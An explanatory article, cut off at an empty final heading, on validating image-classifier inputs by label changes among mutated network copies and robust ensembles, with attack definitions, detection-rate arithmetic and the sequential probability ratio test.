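# Validating a neural network's inputs by voting among mutated copies and robust models

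## What it means for an input to be valid

Input validation is the step at which a system built around a neural network decides, at run time, whether to accept the network's output or reject the input. It matters most where a wrong output does damage before anyone can check it, as when a car misreads a road sign or a filter lets a malicious file through. The network is usually an image classifier, and one way to validate its inputs is to take a vote among several networks. The voters may be mutants, which are copies of the trained network with some weights or neurons changed at random and no retraining, or an ensemble, which is a set of networks for the same task whose outputs the system combines. If the voters agree on a label, the system accepts it; otherwise, it rejects the input and falls back on a person or another safeguard.

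Whether such a vote works depends on what counts as a bad input, and researchers have meant at least three different things by that.

### Classifiers, scores and labels

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and produces one raw score for each class it can name. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

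p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The label is the class with the largest p_i, which is also the class with the largest logit. People usually treat the p_i as probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that labels with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

Most of the experiments use small images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet is much larger and has 1,000 classes.

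Attackers can easily get past the simplest validator, which rejects an input whenever the network's own top score is low. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered MNIST digits so that a network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average score of 97.6% for the wrong labels. This is why consulting other networks is appealing.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

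An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" and, after a change that is hard to see, "turtle".

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

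Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, over three times the common L2 budget of 0.5 for these images. No norm matches human eyesight, as Carlini and Wagner concede. The budget is a convention that makes results comparable, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

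Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a small change is enough because many tiny shifts, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up. If a weighted sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image and a maximum shift of 8/255 per value, that comes to about 96m, roughly what an attacker would get by switching 96 of the values from fully off to fully on.

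Five attacks come up repeatedly. Most use the network's loss, which rises as the network gives the correct class a lower score, and the gradient of that loss, which shows the direction to change each pixel.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.
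- DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between two labels, and repeats until the label changes.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class win, if need be by a margin that the attacker sets in advance.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four attacks that need no tuning: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

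### Three meanings of "valid"

An input can count as valid because the network labels it correctly, because no attacker has altered it, or because it resembles the network's training data (researchers then call it in-distribution). These properties usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. Four images show that an input can have some of them without the others.

| Image | Label correct? | Free of tampering? | In-distribution? |
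|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" | no | yes | yes |
| Cat in a heavily brightened photograph, labelled "cat" | yes | yes | no |
| Digit altered by FGSM, still labelled correctly | yes | no | disputed |
| Frog shown to a network that knows only cats and dogs | no | yes | no |

The frog labelled "ship" and the bright cat come from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). When the test images were made as bright as that cat, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%. Rejecting every image that bright would therefore be reasonable, but it would also discard the network's correct answer for the cat. The altered digit represents a large group, since one network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on attacked digits still labelled about 82% of FGSM's digits correctly. Whether attacked images are out-of-distribution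 is disputed. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) treats them as in-distribution inputs with something added, whereas many of the detection papers that Guérin and colleagues review use attacks as one way to create out-of-distribution data.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should judge an input by whether the network labels it correctly, because the monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for wrongness. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which f gives the true label. A perfect monitor accepts exactly that set, so the ideal monitor changes if an engineer swaps the network. The boundary of "in-distribution" is vaguer. One network, for example, still labelled 80.4% of images correctly after mild brightening, and it is unclear whether those images are outside the distribution. The team tested six monitors on two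 network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar or attacked images. They found that good scores at detecting out-of-distribution data could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores did not identify the one that caught the most errors.

Correctness is easy to score on a labelled test set, but the test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to collect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate monitors for the specified operating conditions, the training distribution and the model's own errors, and treats them as complementary. Its application is finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

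Much of the work on voting and validation starts from two papers that judge an input by whether the network classifies it correctly. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) calls an input adversarial whenever the network's label differs from the true one. This includes ordinary test images that the network mislabels, whereas the usual sense of the word covers only inputs that somebody has altered. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a valid input as a correctly classified one, and its method is meant to reject both attacked images and natural mistakes. It tests an input by its robustness radius, the distance within which no change to the input alters the label. It leaves out inputs that fit none of the classes, such as a frog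 shown to a cat-and-dog network.

The definition of validity determines which rejections count as errors. Rejecting the altered digit that the network labelled correctly is a false alarm if valid means correctly labelled, but a correct detection if valid means free of tampering. Rejecting the unaltered frog labelled "ship" is a correct detection by the first definition and a false alarm by the second. Correctness also suits a vote better, since a vote compares labels and uses no information about who handled the image. And if the validator rejects ordinary mistakes, the remaining answers are more accurate even when there is no attack.

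### Hard votes, soft votes and the right to abstain

An ensemble can combine its members' outputs in two main ways, which can give different results. A hard vote counts the labels the members predict. A soft vote adds up their scores or probabilities and picks the class with the largest total.

Suppose five networks classify one image. Three give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, and the other two give "cat" 0.05 and "dog" 0.95. The hard vote is three to two for "cat". The soft vote sums the probabilities, which gives "cat" 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.75 and "dog" 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.25, so "dog" wins.

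Neither answer is right by definition. The soft vote keeps the information that three members were nearly undecided, which is useful if the scores are reliable. But it also gives more weight to overconfident members, and attackers are good at producing overconfidence. As Croce and Hein note in another context, multiplying all of a network's logits by ten doesn't change any label it gives. Its hard vote therefore stays the same, but it counts ten times as much in a sum of logits. Summing probabilities limits this effect, because no member can contribute more than one to any class, though the rescaled network's probabilities will still move towards zero and one.

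To validate inputs, the ensemble must also be able to reject them. The agreement threshold is the number of members that must agree for the ensemble to answer rather than reject the input. The five networks above answer "cat" with a threshold of three but reject the image with a threshold of four. If the threshold is more than half the membership, two labels can never both reach it. Raising the threshold makes the ensemble harder to fool but also makes it reject more good inputs, so the main practical question is where to set it. A vote among mutants instead uses the label change rate, which is the share of mutants whose label differs from the original network's.

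### Scoring a validator

The detection rate is the share of bad inputs that a validator rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good inputs that it wrongly rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a validator, since one that rejects every input has a perfect detection rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested two detectors that caught about 98% of attacked images on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false alarm rate of 40%.

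The accuracy on accepted inputs is the share of them that the network labels correctly. For example, if a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, a validator with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% rejects 80 of the 100 mislabeled images and 45 of the 900 correctly labeled ones. Of the 875 images it accepts, 855 have correct labels, so accuracy rises from 90% to 97.7%, but one image in eight gets no answer.

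That arithmetic depends heavily on how common bad inputs are. If the same validator guards a network that is wrong on only 1% of its inputs, then out of 10,000 images it rejects 80 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about six in seven rejections are mistakes. Test sets in this field often contain as many attacked images as clean ones, so a false alarm rate that looks harmless there can be far too high in deployment.

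The detection rate and the false alarm rate both change with the threshold, so researchers often summarize them with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect validator scores 1. However, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If a validator may reject only 1% of good inputs, the detection rate at that point on the curve is the relevant measure, and two validators with the same AUROC can differ considerably there.

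Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. When testers run several attacks, as AutoAttack does, an input counts as an error if any of them succeeds. The measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded where these failed. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

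AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that it still cannot show on its own whether a high robust accuracy reflects a strong defence or a weak attack. They also found that the ranking of defences depends on the budget. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

### What the attacker knows

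The same validator can do very well or fail completely in tests, depending on how much the attacker is allowed to know. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the bare network without knowing that a validator exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the validator's design and training method, but has neither the trained validator nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the validator's parameters, and looks for an input that both fools the network and passes the validator. This last kind of attack, designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at all of its parts together, is called an adaptive attack, and most claims for voting eventually have to be tested against one.

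The cases are ordered by difficulty for the attacker, so a tester may not need to run them all. If a zero-knowledge attack succeeds, the defence has failed and there is no need to test attackers who know more. If a perfect-knowledge attack fails, attacks with less information should fail too, provided the tester searched properly.

An attacker with limited knowledge of a network can often still fool it, because different networks often make the same mistakes. An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one network but also fools another. The attacker can therefore train a substitute network, attack that, and send the result to the real target. How well this works depends on the networks. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with an ordinary network and tested them on one trained to resist FGSM, which mislabelled 19.6% of them. When they made the digits with the resistant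 network instead, the ordinary one mislabelled 40.9%. Transfer is the main concern for a vote, because an image that fools all the members in the same way makes them agree on a wrong label.

A defender using randomly mutated copies of a network can generate them once and reuse them, or generate new ones for every input. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the exact copies that will vote in the first case, but only how they are generated in the second, so anyone claiming security against such an attacker should specify which method the defender uses.

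### Adversarial training

A robust model is a network trained to keep its label when someone perturbs the input within a budget, and the usual way to get one is adversarial training: attack the network while it is still learning, and teach it the correct labels of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical by giving equal weight to clean digits and FGSM versions of them, which the training procedure kept recomputing as the network changed. The error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in general form. Training looks for the network parameters θ that solve

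min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label, δ a perturbation within the budget and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. If the worst-case loss were small at every input, no permitted perturbation would fool the network. In practice nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD, having found that 100,000 random starting points around an image led to very similar losses, which is decent evidence that PGD rarely misses something much worse, and falls short of a proof.

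Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. By July 2026 the best network surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reached 75.28% against AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. That same network gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The 96 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than their counterparts. A vote among robust models therefore has members that make more mistakes on clean images, and some of those mistakes will prevent a correct majority.

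## How often mutated copies change the label

Wang and colleagues presented their validator at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Montreal in May 2019. It runs an input through a trained network and a series of mutated copies, and rejects the input if too many copies give a different label from the original. An engineer can set the threshold without any examples of attacks. The mutation technique comes from software engineering, where it serves a different purpose.

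### From testing programs to testing inputs

Mutation testing, which goes back to the 1970s, checks how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and puts a small fault in each, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. An engineer then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if a test that passes on the original program fails on it, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. Tests that miss many planted faults will probably miss real ones too. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, trace that inference to two assumptions: programmers' mistakes are usually small, and tests that catch simple faults also catch most complicated ones.

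The behaviour of a neural network depends mostly on its training data and weights, so mutating its code, for example by swapping plus signs, is of little use. In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed new mutation operators, the rules for making a mutant. Eight corrupt the training data or the training program, for example by falsifying some labels or removing a layer, and the network must then be retrained. Another eight edit the trained network directly, which is much faster.

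Ma and colleagues still wanted to grade a set of tests. They had to redefine the mutation score, because a large set of test images kills almost any mutant. Their version counts, for each mutant, the classes in which at least one image that the original network labelled correctly gets a different label:

mutation score = (classes killed, summed over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

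One experiment tested whether the score tracks quality by comparing test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes with sets in which a single class supplied about 80% of the images. The even sets scored higher in every setting.

Wang and colleagues reversed the procedure by using mutants to judge one image whose correct label is unknown, rather than to grade a set of images with known labels. This makes a common objection to mutating networks less serious. Panichella and Liem doubt that direct edits resemble real faults, since training software doesn't suddenly duplicate a layer or change an activation function. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, report from their own earlier comparison that retrained mutants behave more like real faults than directly edited ones do. They also cite a test on MNIST in which the retrained mutants took more than 123 hours and the edited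 ones less than 49 minutes. A validator can use directly edited mutants, which are faster to produce, because it only needs mutants that disagree with the original network more often on bad inputs than on good ones, whether or not they resemble real faults. An experiment can check this directly.

### Four ways to make a mutant

Wang and colleagues use four of DeepMutation's eight direct edits because the other four did not suit the design of their networks. Each edit alters a small share of the network, and this share is called the mutation rate, γ. A neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, such as the common ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

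- Gaussian fuzzing picks a share γ of all the weights at random. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer, and replaces every chosen weight with a random draw from the normal distribution that has its layer's mean and standard deviation.
- Weight shuffling picks a share γ of the neurons and puts the incoming weights of each one in random order.
- Neuron switch works layer by layer. It picks a share γ of the neurons in a layer and exchanges their weights among them, so that the next layer receives each neuron's signal in the place of another's.
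- Neuron activation inverse picks a share γ of the neurons and multiplies their weights by −1. With ReLU, a neuron that had been active falls silent, and one that had been silent becomes active.

A single neuron shows how strong these edits are. Suppose its inputs are 2, 1 and 0.5 and its weights are 0.5, −1 and 2. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The table gives one possible result of each edit, with invented numbers for the random draw and the neighbouring neuron.

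| Edit | New weights | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, −1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian fuzzing of the second weight | 0.5, 0.3, 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Weight shuffling | 2, 0.5, −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron switch with a neighbour | 1, −3, 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Neuron activation inverse | −0.5, 1, −2 | −1 | 0 |

Gaussian fuzzing is harsher here than in DeepMutation. Ma and colleagues centre the random draw on the weight's old value, so most weights move only a little. Wang and colleagues draw the new value without using the old one.

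The mutants stay close to the original because the edits change so few of its neurons. The team used LeNet, a small network with 236 neurons, for MNIST and GoogLeNet, with 7,914, for CIFAR-10. In the layers that slide a filter across the image, each filter counts as one neuron. A mutation rate of 0.005 on GoogLeNet means inverting 40 neurons, and 0.05 on LeNet means inverting 12.

Some mutants still turn out badly, so a mutant may vote only if its accuracy on the test images is at least 90% of the original network's. GoogLeNet labelled 90.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the minimum for its mutants is about 81.5%. This rule also limits how often a mutant can change the label on images that GoogLeNet had right. Even a mutant that corrected all of GoogLeNet's mistakes could change at most about a fifth of those labels. The rule sets no limit on changes to the labels that GoogLeNet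 had wrong. Selecting mutants this way therefore helps to separate good inputs from bad ones, whether or not the bad ones are especially sensitive to mutation.

### Computing the rate

Let f be the original network, F the set of mutants that passed the quality rule, and x the input. The label change rate is

ς(x) = (number of mutants fᵢ in F with fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of mutants in F)

Suppose the original network labels a photograph "cat". Seven of ten mutants also give "cat", two give "dog" and one gives "frog". Three mutants differ from the original, so the label change rate is 0.3. If the validator rejects anything above 0.2, it rejects this photograph, even though a large majority of the mutants chose "cat". With ten mutants, a limit of 0.2 requires at least eight to agree with the original.

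The formula does not use the true label or the scores behind each vote. It also does not distinguish between the labels that differ from the original network's, so three mutants that all output "dog" count the same as three that output three different labels. The validator can accept only the original network's label. If the mutants mostly output another label, the validator rejects the input instead of correcting the label.

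### What the mutants did with good and bad images

Wang and colleagues collected 500 mutants that met the quality rule for each operator and mutation rate, except for neuron switch at the lowest rate on CIFAR-10, which produced no usable mutants. A likely reason is that this operator selects a fraction of the neurons in each layer separately. At a rate of 0.003, it selects only one neuron from a layer with fewer than 334, but a switch requires at least two.

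The good inputs, called normal, were 1,000 test images that the original network labelled correctly. The bad inputs included practically all the natural mistakes, meaning unaltered test images that the network mislabelled, with 171 from MNIST and 951 from CIFAR-10. The rest came from five attacks, with up to 1,000 successful examples from each. Three of the attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and the L2 version of C&W. The fourth, JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), changes a few pixels drastically, at each step choosing the pair that most raises the score of the attacker's chosen label. The fifth was a black-box attack, which runs FGSM on a substitute network and relies on the resulting examples transferring to the original network.

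All of these attacks targeted only the original network, so the experiments cover only zero-knowledge attackers, who do not know that the mutants exist. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), two of whom co-wrote the mutant study, state in *Attack as Defense* that many defences are ineffective against adaptive attacks. The networks in the mutant study were also small, as was usual in 2019. Later detection work, such as *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), includes tests on ImageNet.

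The table gives the average label change rates for neuron activation inverse, at the mutation rates that the team later used for detection.

| Input | MNIST, rate 0.05 | CIFAR-10, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88% | 5.05% |
| Natural mistake | 32.53% | 32.18% |
| FGSM | 54.54% | 27.87% |
| JSMA | 59.07% | 47.75% |
| C&W | 27.73% | 33.95% |
| Black-box | 53.97% | 21.66% |
| DeepFool | 50.30% | 47.70% |

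On average, mutated copies change the label much more often for every kind of bad input than for normal images. The gap is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.91 percentage points for normal CIFAR-10 images and ±1.60 for C&W. Natural mistakes behave much like attacks, which a validator needs if it is to catch wrong labels of any origin. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most bad inputs lie near the boundary between two labels, so a small shift of the boundary relabels them.

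On CIFAR-10, however, every kind of bad input kept its wrong label in more than half of the mutants on average. For C&W images, about two-thirds of the mutants repeated the original network's mistake. A majority vote among mutants would therefore often confirm the wrong label. Bad inputs can still be detected because the minority of mutants that change the label is larger than usual, which is why the threshold has to be so low.

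Raising the mutation rate makes label changes more frequent for both normal and adversarial images, but reduces the ratio between their averages. On CIFAR-10, the average label change rate for C&W images was nine times that for normal images at a mutation rate of 0.003, under seven times at 0.005 and under six times at 0.007. A larger ratio does not always make adversarial images easier to detect, because detection depends on how much the individual images in the two groups overlap. On MNIST at a mutation rate of 0.01, the ratio for FGSM images was about 370 with neuron switch, because the normal average was only 0.12%, and 37 with activation inverse. Yet neuron switch was the worst of the four operators at distinguishing FGSM images from normal ones.

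### How well the rate separates them

Wang and colleagues used AUROC, which reflects that overlap, to compare their operators with two earlier detectors. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) combines a measure of how typical the input looks in the network's last hidden layer with a measure of how much the output varies under dropout, which switches off neurons at random. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) leaves the network unchanged, makes small random changes to the input, and counts how often the label changes. The CIFAR-10 results follow.

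| Bad input | Density and dropout | Random input changes | Activation inverse | Gaussian fuzzing | Neuron switch | Weight shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.722 | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.756 | 0.846 |
| JSMA | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.936 | 0.973 |
| C&W | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.846 | 0.899 |
| Black-box | – | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
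| Natural mistake | – | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.833 | 0.876 |

On MNIST, all four operators scored between 0.909 and 0.998. Across both datasets, a mutation operator had the best score in six of ten comparisons, excluding DeepFool, which had no baseline figures. But that count uses the best of the four operators in each comparison, and nobody knows in advance which operator will work best against the next attack. Activation inverse alone beat the baselines in five of the ten. The baseline figures also seem to come from earlier papers rather than from a rerun on the same networks, so small differences mean little.

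On natural mistakes, changing the network at random scores 0.919 and changing the image at random scores 0.915. This is practically a tie, and the second method needs only one network. Neither baseline simply checks the network's own top score, which is a weak test against attacks but would have been a natural competitor on ordinary mistakes.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang and colleagues reject an image if its label change rate exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold from normal images alone, because attacks differ and a new one could produce any average rate. The threshold is the upper end of the confidence interval for the normal average, multiplied by a factor ρ of at least 1. For activation inverse on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 1, it is 5.05% + 0.91% = 5.96%, so an image passes only if about 94% of the mutants agree with the original. The validator checks the mutants one at a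 time and stops when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the image.

That threshold sits barely above the average for good inputs, so many good inputs are bound to fail.

| Operator | Bad inputs rejected, MNIST | Normal inputs accepted, MNIST | Bad inputs rejected, CIFAR-10 | Normal inputs accepted, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 74.0% |
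| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 92.9% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 94.7% | 56.6% | 84.6% |

The detection rates are averages over the attacks and natural mistakes together. The CIFAR-10 averages leave out the black-box attack, because the substitute network was less than 50% accurate.

Activation inverse has the highest detection rate on both datasets, and Wang and colleagues recommend it along with Gaussian fuzzing. On CIFAR-10, fuzzing catches five percentage points fewer of the bad inputs but passes five points more of the good ones. Raising ρ leads to fewer false alarms and more missed attacks with any operator, and the team advises keeping it small where safety matters most.

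A false alarm rate of 26% is hard to live with when bad inputs are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that someone has attacked, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that point to a real attack is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack and the network labels all the others correctly. With activation inverse on CIFAR-10, the validator would reject 906 of the 1,000 attacks in a million inputs, along with 259,740 (26%) of the 999,000 good inputs. Only about 0.35% of the rejected inputs would be attacks. The MNIST figures give about 0.9%. For half of the rejected CIFAR-10 inputs to be attacks at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 26% to about 0.09%.

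The validator is therefore close to useless for spotting attackers at these settings unless attacks are common. It does better as a filter for wrong labels, because GoogLeNet's own mistakes are far more frequent than one in a thousand. Out of 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with no attacks among them, the network labels 9,050 correctly and 950 wrongly. Wang and colleagues show the detection rate for natural mistakes only in a chart, so the calculation below assumes that the overall average of 90.6% applies to them.

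| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 6,697 | 2,353 |
| Labelled wrongly | 89 | 861 |

Accuracy on the accepted images is 6,697 out of 6,786, or 98.7%, compared with 90.5% for the network alone. However, the system answers only 68% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of the answers it withholds would have been right. The assumption about natural mistakes is probably optimistic, since their AUROC is lower than that of JSMA or DeepFool, but even if the validator caught only 80% of them, accuracy on accepted images would still be 97.2%.

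Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. A service that sorts photographs overnight might be able to pass a third of them to a person, but a car can't do that with a third of the road signs it meets. The same calculation gives a better result on MNIST, where accuracy rises from 98.3% to 99.9% with 88% coverage, but the network made few mistakes there to begin with. The validator would reject about 1,180 digits to avoid about 164 mistakes.

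### Other networks and inputs that resist mutation

In *GGT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) reran the method on different networks while testing a competing method of their own. They used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and allowed at most 100 mutants per input, compared with 500 in the original study. The original method detected 74.7% of the bad inputs on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN.

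Their AUROC figures are much closer to the originals. Activation inverse scored 0.924 on natural mistakes in CIFAR-10, against 0.919 in the first study, and between 0.876 and 0.966 on the bad inputs from SVHN. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so much of the lost detection probably comes from the threshold and the cap on mutants. The label change rate still usually ranked bad inputs above good ones, at least with that operator. Gaussian fuzzing scored lower on SVHN, from 0.668 to 0.838. An engineer who moves the validator to a new network can't assume that the old operator and settings will work there.

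Chen and colleagues also selected 500 bad inputs to which the network gave a score above 0.9 for the wrong label. Detection fell to 58.7% on CIFAR-10 and 32.6% on SVHN. An attacker can produce such inputs without knowing anything about the mutants, by setting a large margin in the C&W attack.

Some bad inputs change label less often than good ones. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the network itself, often by poisoning its training data, so that any image carrying a certain mark, or trigger, gets the attacker's chosen label. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed that images with the trigger keep their wrong label under mutation even more reliably than good images keep the right one. The ordinary validator would accept these images because their label change rate is near zero. To catch them,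 the researchers raised the mutation rate until most good images changed label, then rejected the images that did not.

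## How many copies to consult, and which ones

Each mutant that votes requires another run of a network, so the validator should stop once the outcome is clear. If the first 15 mutants all change an image's label, running hundreds more is unnecessary. If two of the first 40 change it, it is too early to tell. Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in 1947, to decide when to stop.

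### The sequential test

The test chooses between two hypotheses about an input's label change rate, ς(x):

- H₀: ς(x) is above the threshold ς_h, so the validator should reject the input.
- H₁: ς(x) is at or below ς_h, so the validator should accept it.

Here ς(x) means the rate across all the mutants that the operator could produce, and the mutants run so far are a sample of them. No sample of reasonable size can distinguish a rate just above the threshold from one just below it. The engineer therefore picks a margin δ and treats the range from ς_h − δ to ς_h + δ as an indifference region, where either verdict will do. The test compares the two ends of that region, p₁ = ς_h − δ and p₀ = ς_h + δ. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, it computes

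pr = [p₁^z · (1 − p₁)^(n − z)] / [p₀^z · (1 − p₀)^(n − z)]

The numerator is the probability of the observed results if the true rate is p₁, and the denominator is their probability if it is p₀. A label change lowers the ratio and an unchanged label raises it. The validator rejects the input if the ratio, pr, falls to β/(1 − α) or below, accepts it if pr reaches (1 − β)/α or above, and otherwise runs another mutant. The engineer chooses α and β in advance, where α limits the chance of accepting an input whose rate is p₀ or higher and β limits the chance of rejecting one whose rate is p₁ or lower.

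For activation inverse on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 5.96%, δ is a tenth of that, and α and β are both 0.05. This makes p₁ 5.36% and p₀ 6.56%, and the test stops when the ratio reaches 1/19 or 19. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a running total, with stopping points at −2.944 and +2.944. Each label change subtracts 0.2007, about as much as 16 unchanged labels add at 0.0127 each.

Fifteen label changes in a row bring the total to −3.01, and the test rejects the input. Acceptance takes much longer, because each mutant that leaves the label unchanged adds only 0.01268, so it takes 233 in a row to reach 2.944. If 34% of mutants change an input's label, about the average for C&W images, the total falls by 0.06 per mutant on average, and the test needs about 50 mutants to reject the input.

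| Input's label change rate | Mutants needed, on average | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 233 | accept |
| 5.05% (the average for normal images) | about 1,500 | accept |
| 5.96% (the threshold) | about 3,400 | either |
| 20% | about 100 | reject |
| 34% | about 50 | reject |
| 100% | 15 | reject |

These figures assume that the validator updates the ratio after every mutant, as Wald's test does. Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode updates it only after a label change, so the test would never stop for an input whose label never changed.

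Running the same number of mutants on every input would take about 4,300 per input with the same margin and error limits, so the sequential test needs far fewer on clear cases. The reduction is smallest for normal images, which are usually the most common, because the threshold is so close to their average that even an image whose label never changes needs 233 mutants.

Widening the indifference region shortens the test. With δ doubled, eight label changes in a row are enough to reject an input and 117 unchanged labels are enough to accept it, but the error limits no longer cover rates between 4.8% and 7.2%. Raising the threshold makes rejections slower. Wang and colleagues keep δ fixed when they raise it, so each label change counts for less, and at twice the threshold a rejection takes at least 30 changes.

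### Running out of mutants

The test is certain to end if the supply of mutants is unlimited, but Wang and colleagues had 500 per setting. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, the test can use all 500 without reaching a verdict on an image if between 16 and 43 of them change its label. The published algorithms do not specify what to do with such an image.

A tighter limit, such as the 100 mutants that Chen and colleagues allowed in their rerun, matters more. With the settings above, 100 unchanged labels bring the total to only 1.27, so the test could never accept an image. An image would need at least 20 label changes to be rejected on the hundredth mutant, so the limit would in effect raise the threshold from about 6% to about 20%. Chen and colleagues used different networks and thresholds, so these figures do not apply to their rerun, but the same effect probably explains part of the drop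 in detection they found.

### What the error limits cover

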